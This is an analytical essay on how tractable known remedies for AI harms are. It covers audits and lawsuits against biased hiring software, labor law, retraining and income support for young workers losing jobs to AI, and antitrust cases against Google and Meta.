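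Audits are still a known remedy despite the city's poor enforcement record, but that record is evidence against calling them tractable if tractability depends on enforcement.

### The courts

Audits matter more if someone can use them in court. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Many large employers use Workday's software to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after employers using the software rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which made him suspect that no person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

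Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to continue in July 2024, partly on the theory that the company could be acting as the employers' agent. If that theory holds, it would fill a gap left by Local Law 144, which puts duties on employers but none on the companies that build the tools. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

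In June 2026 Lin let most of an amended complaint proceed, including claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Duane Morris lawyers stress in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that she did not rule on whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and a spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that the tools look "only at job qualifications" and that customers control their own hiring. Looking only at qualifications isn't a complete defense, since the health care algorithm discriminated without using race. Lin likewise refused to drop a claim that Workday's software screens people out by proxies such as gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability.

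On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed nationwide classes and to break up the group of 15,000. It argued that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the group's members, and that each employer configures the features and makes its own decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. These are one side's arguments, but if Workday is right about the ages, the most important lawsuit has the same problem of missing demographic data that spoils many New York audits. Lin has set a hearing for March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

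Such cases are rare. Experts think this may be partly because many applicants don't know an employer has used AI on them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. Notices to applicants could help, so finding only 13 notices among 391 employers is a more serious failure than it first appears.

The federal government could bring cases without waiting for applicants to discover bias, but in 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. Jerry Maatman, a partner at Duane Morris, describes the order as outlawing the theory for the EEOC's actions. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, and private plaintiffs, including Mobley, still rely on disparate impact, but they lack a federal agency's investigative powers.

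### Delays and retreats in new legislation

Colorado passed the broadest American law on AI discrimination in May 2024 and then replaced it before it took effect. The original act required companies using "high-risk" systems to assess their impact, run risk-management programs and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Industry and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act, worried that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. The legislature delayed the start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

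The new law drops all three requirements, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). A company must instead tell people beforehand that it uses an automated system for an important decision, such as hiring or lending. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and they can correct wrong data and ask for review by a person with authority to overrule the system. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but only the state attorney general can bring a case, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

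These rights could help someone rejected because of a mistake in their file. They are less useful against disparate impact, which shows up only when someone compares many applicants. The law does void contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto another party. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* predicts that legal risk will lead many companies to keep the risk-management programs the state no longer requires, but the law is not yet in force, so this prediction is untested. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed against the original act, and that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

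The European Union has kept its stricter rules but postponed them. Its AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and requires, among other things, risk management and checks on training data. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The act's main rules on biased hiring tools will therefore take effect more than three years after its adoption.

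California's AB 1405, from 2026, provides for a public registry of auditors. That would help somewhat, since Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the auditor in 3.4 percent of New York's audits. But a registry won't give auditors better data or oblige employers to act on bad results.

### Whether more resources would fix enforcement

Defenders of the argument from tractability can reply that weak enforcement is a reason for more funding. Money can hire more inspectors and lawyers, and their methods need no scientific breakthrough. The best support for this reply is the Comptroller's review, in which a more careful search found many more possible violations.

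Finding a missing audit doesn't by itself reduce discrimination. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, and the city can't order it to change the tool. Extra inspectors would help more if the council also set a minimum ratio, required employers to justify or replace tools that fell below it, and stopped letting employers decide whether the law covers them. Those changes require votes rather than money, and Colorado shows that legislators can also vote against such protections. Doubling the EEOC's budget would also do little for disparate-impact cases while the president opposes them.

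Nobody has measured how much discrimination any of this spending would prevent. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 is reducing employment discrimination, increasing it or only making it harder to monitor. So nobody knows what share of the problem another ten percent of funding would solve, even for the best-studied law of its kind. A critic may reasonably expect that share to be substantial, but this would be a forecast about work not yet done, like the forecasts alignment researchers make when they ask for funding.

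Extra money may do more good if it funds audits like those by Raji and Obermeyer, in which a few researchers examine a particular product and publish what they find. Their results came quickly and led to specific repairs. But these audits are among the best known because they succeeded, so the average return is probably lower. When the American Civil Liberties Union published its own test of Amazon's facial recognition product, Amazon replied that life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it.

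## What labor law, retraining and income support achieve against job loss

An employer that replaces its staff's work with AI usually breaks no law, so courts can't offer a remedy as they can in a discrimination case. Governments instead regulate dismissals, pay for retraining and replace part of workers' lost income. These measures predate AI by decades, and economists have tested some of them far more thoroughly than anyone has tested audits of hiring software. How well they work against job loss from AI depends first on who is losing work.

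### Who is losing work

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how far a large language model could automate their tasks, then compared employment across the fifths since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

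The sample showed no widespread job loss. Employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

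A gap of 19 percent does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

The gap has widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. (Earlier editions of the study led with 13 percent for July 2025, but that figure was calculated differently and can't be compared with the 19.) The gap came from hiring, which matters a great deal for the choice of remedy. Employers did not dismiss more young people in exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

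It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference drops to about 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI reduces employment, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that the results describe a pattern without establishing its cause.

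*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York unemployment rate of 5.6 percent for recent American graduates in the second quarter of 2026. This rate can understate the damage because it counts a graduate working in a bar as employed. The same source gives an underemployment rate of 42 percent.

### The dispute over the cause

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs AI can do are largely jobs people can do from home, and the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. A study that measures only exposure to AI may therefore pick up the effect of remote work.

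Taken separately, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that firms with remote teams prefer people who already know the job because supervising new staff and learning from colleagues are both harder at a distance.

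The timing gives this account some support. Harvard economist David Deming says the decline in junior hiring began about six months before the release of ChatGPT, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, so something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline. The timing doesn't show what has deepened the decline since, and the gap in the payroll data kept growing through mid-2026, several years after the move to remote work.

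The two research teams disagree even when they use the same measure of remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their results with Lambert and Schindler's measure, the 18-point difference fell only to about 15. This may be partly because the teams studied different outcomes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work in the United States, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of new hires in four countries, which can fall because firms hire more senior people.

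A third possibility is that the job market is weak for young people generally. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. This is decent evidence that AI is not the whole cause, but the two groups could be losing work for different reasons.

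Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If remote work is to blame, employers could bring new staff into the office more often and give them mentors. A researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls remote work "a much more manageable problem" than displacement by AI. In that case, retraining a young programmer as a nurse would waste skills that a better-run office could use. If employers are hiring too few workers of all kinds, lower interest rates or more public spending would help more than mentoring or retraining. If AI is the main cause, Lambert and Schindler accept that "more dramatic policy remedies" would be necessary.

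The dispute over which job losses AI caused matters less for remedies that don't depend on the cause. Eligible workers receive unemployment benefits whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession. A program only for workers displaced by AI needs someone to decide which layoffs AI caused, and economists with hundreds of millions of records can't yet agree on that even for whole occupations.

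### Notice, bargaining and dismissal rules

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI and employment. SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). That person may use the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it. The employer must give a dismissed employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of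 2026* that SB 947 would be the first such law in the country.

The law protects people against careless or mistaken dismissal. A delivery driver whom a scoring system marks as slow because of a road closure would have a better chance of keeping the job. But the law does not stop a manager from laying off ten clerks after reading a report and deciding that software can now do their work, because the manager has not relied on an automated system to choose whom to fire. The law also does not cover refusals to hire. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier version that covered hiring and promotion as well. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even the most innocuous tools.

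Enforcement may be modest too. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors bring the cases. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages themselves. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules, which helps enforcement because the employer holds the records.

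The second law, SB 951, deals with layoffs caused by AI. California already required employers with at least 75 workers at a site to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days, but analysts for the California Assembly noted that employers did not have to say when AI was the cause. Under the new law, if AI or other automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must give the number of jobs, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly totals.

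Sixty days' notice gives people time to look for work while they still have a salary, and the totals could eventually help settle the argument over what causes layoffs. But employers classify themselves, as they do in New York's audits of hiring tools. A company that wants to avoid press coverage for replacing people with machines can attribute layoffs to weak sales. Another may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, to please investors. The rule does not cover layoffs at small firms or layoffs of 20 people at a time.

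The larger difficulty is that young workers lose out mostly because employers hire fewer of them, which leaves no layoff to report. Earlier drafts of the bill would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and one draft would have given displaced workers at larger firms first claim on the firm's other jobs, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The final law drops both provisions and calls for a state department to report on hiring by January 1, 2028.

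A rule against dismissals may not stop firms from filling new openings with AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which firms can fill 250 initial positions with people or with AI that costs 70 percent of the human wage. AI reduced human employment by 12.2 workers on average. When dismissals were made so expensive that they stopped, employment still fell by 5.0, because firms used AI to fill openings that would otherwise have gone to people. A strict ban would thus have prevented over half the loss in this model, which leaves out effects such as firms moving abroad. The split between layoffs and lost openings depends on the invented market, and here layoffs caused most of the loss, unlike in the payroll data.

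Collective bargaining can go further than notice, because a union can negotiate over how an employer uses the technology. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-generated text as source material to cut a writer's pay or credit. The contract can't make a studio commission more shows. Unions represent only a small minority of American private-sector workers, and recent graduates who haven't found a job have no employer to bargain with.

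### Retraining

Retraining aims to move people toward work that employers still want done. The broadest review is *What Works?* by Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), which pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of job programs in many countries. The studies compared participants with similar people who did not take part, and a minority assigned people to the two groups at random. Training raised the probability of employment by about 2 percentage points in the first year after a program and by 6 to 7 points later. People can't search for jobs while in class, so the early results understate the benefit.

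A gain of 6 or 7 percentage points is useful, but most participants would have had the same employment status without the program. If 50 of 100 participants would have found work anyway, training raises the number to 56 or 57.

Some retraining programs do much better. Sectoral training prepares people for particular jobs in an industry where local employers are hiring. These programs usually also screen applicants carefully and help participants find work. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomized trials of several programs for low-wage workers and reported earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. The gains came mainly from participants moving into better-paid occupations, rather than from higher employment rates.

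Year Up, one of the programs with the largest effects, is especially relevant because it serves people aged 18 to 24. It gives them about six months of classes and a six-month internship, often in information technology or finance. A federally funded trial randomly assigned 2,544 applicants to the program or to a control group that could seek other help. Soon after the program ended, participants' quarterly earnings were 53 percent higher than the control group's. The program cost about $28,000 per person, and the employers that took interns paid much of that.

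These results are a limited guide for AI policy because language models can partly do many entry-level office jobs in information technology and finance. A program that placed people well in 2014 might be training them for a shrinking occupation in 2027, and its trial can't show whether it would still work.

Ordinary public retraining has a weaker record than the best sectoral programs. Fortson, Rotz, Burkander and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, studied the main federal job program in 28 randomly selected areas of the United States. They randomly gave some people access to counseling alone and others access to counseling plus money for training. Over 30 months, access to training money did not raise earnings, though counseling from staff did help. Thirty months may be too short to judge long courses, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a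 larger budget for the existing system would reproduce Year Up's results.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey, Ni and Pilossoph, 2025) provides the closest evidence on AI. It covers 1.6 million periods of participation in American job programs from 2012 to 2023, and compares people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but their returns were 25 percent lower than those of less exposed workers. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily had returns 29 percent lower than those who chose more general training.

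The comparison was not randomized, so the people who chose training may already have been more determined. Most of the data also predate the wide use of language models. Even so, the study casts doubt on the popular advice that people threatened by AI should train to work with it. It also counts against complete pessimism about retraining, since people in exposed jobs did benefit from some form of it.

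### Wage insurance and unemployment insurance

People who lose a long-held job often earn less in the next one, and the loss can last for years. Wage insurance pays part of the difference. Under a scheme attached to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by foreign competition, those aged 50 or over could receive half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If a machinist who had earned $45,000 took a job at $35,000, the scheme would add $5,000 a year.

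In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who were just old enough to qualify for wage insurance when they lost their jobs with people slightly too young. The eligible group returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They estimate that the insurance paid for itself, because people who worked sooner paid more tax and drew fewer benefits.

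An older randomized trial had less encouraging results. In the 1990s, Canada's Earnings Supplement Project offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a new full-time job. The offer produced only a small, temporary rise in full-time work. The Canadian workers had lost their jobs for many reasons, while the Americans were older people from industries competing with imports, who perhaps had more to gain from accepting a lower wage early.

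Unemployment insurance has a more limited aim, to keep people out of hardship while they look for work. In *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow American households that received it. Spending fell moderately when the job ended and by a further 12 percent when the benefits ran out, which suggests that the payments had been preventing a larger drop. The government could make these payments without knowing why the jobs had disappeared.

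Both kinds of insurance fit the present harm badly. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings and the loss of a job, so a graduate who never gets a first job can't claim it. Wage insurance requires an earlier wage, and the American scheme served people over 50, for whom the ADP data show no comparable employment gap. A government could pay new graduates an allowance while they look for work, or subsidize employers that hire them, but the evaluations above tested neither policy.

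Politics can also end a remedy that works, as it did with American wage insurance. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which provided it, lapse in July 2022, and the program stopped accepting newly displaced workers. In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to explore severance standards, employment insurance and support for displaced workers (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026), but the order does not yet fund any payments to workers.

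### Whether the remedies would scale

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who lost work while most of the economy kept hiring. Someone who trains as a medical technician after a factory closes needs hospitals that are hiring. If AI reduced demand for many occupations at once, trainees would compete for fewer openings, and a program could look successful in a trial even if it only changed who got the jobs.

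*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo, Gurgand and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment that tested whether helping some job seekers hurts others. The program offered intensive help to young, educated job seekers in 235 local areas, and the researchers randomly varied the share of eligible people who received the offer in each area, from none to all. After eight months, people with the offer were more likely to have a stable job than those without it. But part of the gain came from job seekers in the same areas who had no offer and became less likely to find work, and this effect was larger where jobs were scarce. The program helped people search for jobs but didn't teach them new skills, so training might do better by filling vacancies that would otherwise have stayed open. The result is still discouraging, because the participants closely resemble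 the young graduates in the American payroll data.

The retraining study of AI-exposed workers is consistent with this, since its positive returns came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. But in their much larger collection, Card and colleagues found that programs were more likely to have positive effects during recessions. One possible reason is that trainees give up less paid work when jobs are scarce. However, recessions are a poor guide to automation because the jobs lost in them usually come back.

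The evidence that income support would scale is stronger. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to self-employed people who had never qualified. Within months the system was supporting tens of millions of people. Some payments were late and a great deal of money was lost to fraud, but the expansion showed that a government can increase payments far faster than it can recruit teachers or persuade employers to join a training scheme. The expansion was temporary, and a permanent one would need a lasting source of revenue. If AI raised output while reducing employment, the money would exist, but more of it would go to company owners, and a tax system that relies on wages would have to change to collect it.

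A broad shock may also never arrive, or may arrive slowly enough for new kinds of work to replace lost jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues, based partly on US data since 1978 on employment by firm age, that job losses appear before job creation. If this pattern holds for AI, governments would need to support people through a gap of some years, which existing programs could do with more money. The current evidence of losses concentrated among young workers fits such a gap better than a general collapse in employment.

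Lost income is therefore among the more tractable harms from AI under the strict definition. If benefits replace a tenth of what displaced workers lose, doubling them replaces roughly another tenth, as long as the higher benefits don't lead people to stop looking for work. Lost careers are much harder to make up for. Lambert and Schindler stress that people acquire most of their working skills in their first jobs, so a cohort that misses those jobs may earn less for many years, and the firms that did not hire them will later have fewer experienced people to promote.

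## What antitrust achieves against concentration in AI markets

A handful of companies supply most of the advanced chips, rented computing power and leading models that AI products need. Suppliers in a concentrated market can charge more than they could under competition, favor some customers and cut off others. Antitrust law is a known remedy that the American government has used against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. In cases it has brought since 2020, the government has beaten Google twice and lost to Meta once, but it has not broken up either company.

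### How a case proceeds

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, allows a company to hold a monopoly it earned with a better product but forbids winning or keeping one by shutting rivals out. The government therefore has to prove that a company has monopoly power and that it used unlawful means to get or keep that power.

Lawyers usually begin by defining the market, because a company's share depends on which products count. The standard test imagines a single company selling everything in the proposed market and considers whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5 percent. If too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow and should include whatever they would switch to. The largest share of customers the company could afford to lose is:

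price increase / (price increase + profit margin)

with both terms as percentages of the original price. Suppose 1,000 customers pay $20 a month for chatbots that cost $11 a month each to run, a margin of 45 percent. The largest bearable loss is 5/(5 + 45), or 10 percent. At $21 the company would earn $10 per customer instead of $9, so it needs 900 customers to match its old profit of $9,000. If fewer than 100 would leave, chatbots are a market of their own. If more would leave for search engines, search belongs in the market too. The test is hard to apply to free products, and lawyers then argue over features, quality and what people do when a product is unavailable.

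After defining the market, the government has to show that the company's conduct harmed competition, and the company can answer that the conduct had benefits. If the judge finds a violation, a separate hearing on remedies usually follows, and then appeals. A structural remedy, such as a forced sale, changes who owns the business. A conduct remedy leaves the company whole but orders it, for example, to share data or drop exclusive contracts. A forced sale may be difficult, but it happens once, while conduct remedies need years of supervision by people who know less about the products than the company does.

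### The Google search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. According to the California Lawyers Association, Google locked up the main ways people reach a search engine, at the expense of rivals such as Bing and DuckDuckGo. A search engine improves by recording which results people click, so a rival with few users has less data to learn from and struggles to attract more. In August 2024, after a trial in autumn 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolized general search and the text advertising that appears beside it.

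Mehta announced remedies on September 2, 2025, and issued a six-year final judgment on December 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) sets out the terms. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. It has to give "qualified competitors" part of its index of web pages and data on what users click. It also has to sell them its search results for up to five years, so that a new search engine can show users good results while it builds its own system. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries.

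The government had also asked for the sale of Chrome, and of the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years. Mehta refused both requests. Under a 2001 appeals ruling in the Microsoft case, a breakup requires a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly, and he found that lawful advantages, including the quality of Google's search, had also played an important part. He added that selling Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" because the browser relies on Google's engineers and infrastructure.

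Of the remedies Mehta refused, the most contested was a ban on paying to be the default. Google may still pay, as long as the deal is not exclusive and lasts no more than a year. Mehta reasoned that under a ban, phone makers and small browser developers might keep Google as the default anyway and lose the income. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, replies that limits on the contracts are unlikely to do much, because the court accepted that no other company could outbid Google. He is more hopeful about the shared data and search results, if Google has to offer them at a fair price and keep the data up to date.

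Generative AI hardly existed as a business when the case began. In 2025 Mehta wrote that it had "changed the course of this case" (Fortune, 2025). Chatbots had begun to compete for questions that people used to type into Google, which gave him a reason for restraint. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Google Dodges Breakup In Landmark Antitrust Ruling Over Its Search Engine* that generative AI also gave him a reason to extend the remedies to the Gemini app, to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to a multibillion-dollar deal to build Gemini into Siri. Sharma takes this as a sign that Google can still use its money and position in search to win in AI.

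The two sides now disagree over whether AI companies should receive Google's data. Google told the appeals court that AI products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers and that their makers are succeeding without its help (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). In November 2026 the committee of technical experts overseeing the sharing said it was feasible to give AI companies Google's search results while blocking "grounding", which means basing a chatbot's answers on retrieved search results (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). A chatbot company would probably want the results mainly for grounding, so the restriction could make the results much less useful.

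Google has shared little so far. The remedies formally took effect in February 2026, but by May nobody had settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. At a hearing on October 30, Mehta expressed concern about continued delays in the preparations (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. The Justice Department and most of the states want tougher remedies. The states argue that without a ban on payments, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the suit began (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up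 Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Google's advertising technology and Meta

The government has fared no better with breakups in its other two large cases.

| Case | Suit | Ruling on monopoly | Remedy | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Google lost, August 2024 | Conduct remedies, September 2025 | Both sides appealing |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Google lost, April 2025 | Conduct remedies, September 2026 | Google planning to appeal |
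| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | None | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) appealing |

The second Google case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with one Google product, an ad server, and auction it through another, an exchange called AdX. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied the two together. She ordered Google to let publishers use either one alone and to send the exchange's bids to rival ad servers on equal terms. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent.

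Brinkema refused to order the sale of AdX. The government had not named a viable buyer, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Moving comparable systems had taken other companies five to eight years, while Google could carry out all the conduct remedies within 15 months. But she called the question "arguably closer" than in the search case, because Google had acquired these monopolies unlawfully as well as maintaining them. In early October the parties were still arguing over the wording of the final judgment, including who would nominate the monitor, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The remedies take effect 60 days after Brinkema signs the judgment.

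Meta won the FTC's antitrust case because of how the judge defined the market. The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors. No regulator opposed either deal at the time, according to Verdict's *US FTC pursues appeal in failed case against Meta's acquisitions*. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Facebook and Instagram had few rivals. Judge James Boasberg decided that the market also included TikTok and YouTube, partly because users had moved to Meta's apps when India banned TikTok, and that Meta had no monopoly in this larger market.

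The FTC argues on appeal that Judge Boasberg should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case reached trial more than four years later (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta defends the later date. If Meta is right, a company can escape liability for a monopoly that fades while the lawsuit is pending. But a breakup ordered after the monopoly has gone would do little for competition, even if the purchases had done real harm earlier.

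American enforcers have failed in all three recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Their monopoly cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

### What earlier interventions achieved

Economists have studied older cases in which the remedies had decades to work. The clearest evidence comes from the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the company that made its equipment. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, but AT&T had to license all its existing patents, about 7,800, free of charge and stay out of most other industries.

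In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer measured how other companies used Bell's patents by counting how often later patents cited them. They compared these counts with citations to other patents of the same age and technology that had previously been cited about as often. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

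The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications equipment. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so an inventor with a better telephone switch had a free license but hardly any potential buyers. The researchers conclude that compulsory licensing without a structural remedy did not open the market that Bell controlled. The Google search remedies may have the same weakness, because they also share a dominant company's assets while leaving it able to pay for the best distribution. Google's data might do more for a new kind of AI product than for another search engine.

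Bell's breakup came in 1984, ten years after a second government suit. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting then grew in volume and variety. Bell could be divided fairly naturally between its local telephone networks and the rest of the business, whereas Chrome and AdX are much more deeply embedded in Google's systems.

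The Microsoft case is more similar to today's cases but harder to interpret. The government sued in 1998 over Microsoft's efforts to stop the Netscape browser from threatening Windows. A judge ordered the company split in two, the appeals court reversed that order in 2001, and a settlement then required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to license the technical rules Windows computers use to communicate with servers. *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (Page and Childers, 2007) describes how documenting those rules became by far the hardest part of the settlement to carry out. Court supervision lasted until 2011.

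In *Innovation and Profitability Following Antitrust Intervention Against a Dominant Platform*, Thatchenkery and Katila (2023) studied business software companies that depended on Microsoft's platform. They found that these companies innovated more after the intervention but became less profitable, which fits with more competition among them. The finding doesn't settle the popular claim that the case made room for Google, because nobody can observe how an unsupervised Microsoft would have treated a young search company. Windows stayed dominant on personal computers.

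Studies of single famous cases can mislead because researchers choose cases with interesting outcomes. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai, Jeffers and colleagues, 2023) covers all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department filed from 1971 to 2018. It compares industries in states the lawsuits targeted with the same industries in other states. Employment rose by 5.4 percent and business formation by 4.1 percent, and the gains lasted. These are large effects, but the comparison works only for industries that serve local customers, where the typical case is very different from a suit against a global software platform.

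*Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* (Crandall and Winston, 2003) is far more skeptical. It reviews landmark monopoly cases going back to Standard Oil and finds little evidence that the remedies helped consumers. Often the remedy failed because the market had changed before it arrived. The review can't show how many companies behaved better for fear of being sued. This deterrence may be the largest benefit of enforcement, and it is the hardest to measure.

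### Chips, cloud, models and distribution

Concentration in AI can arise at several layers. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the cloud computing that developers use to train and run their models. Fewer companies can afford to train a leading model than to build a product on one. Whoever controls the phone, browser or search page can influence which model people use.

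Elon Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI over the last of these layers in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT's exclusive integration into the iPhone shut out rivals such as Musk's chatbot Grok. Apple left the case in September 2026 under a confidential settlement. OpenAI, which says the integration isn't exclusive, faces a jury trial on March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

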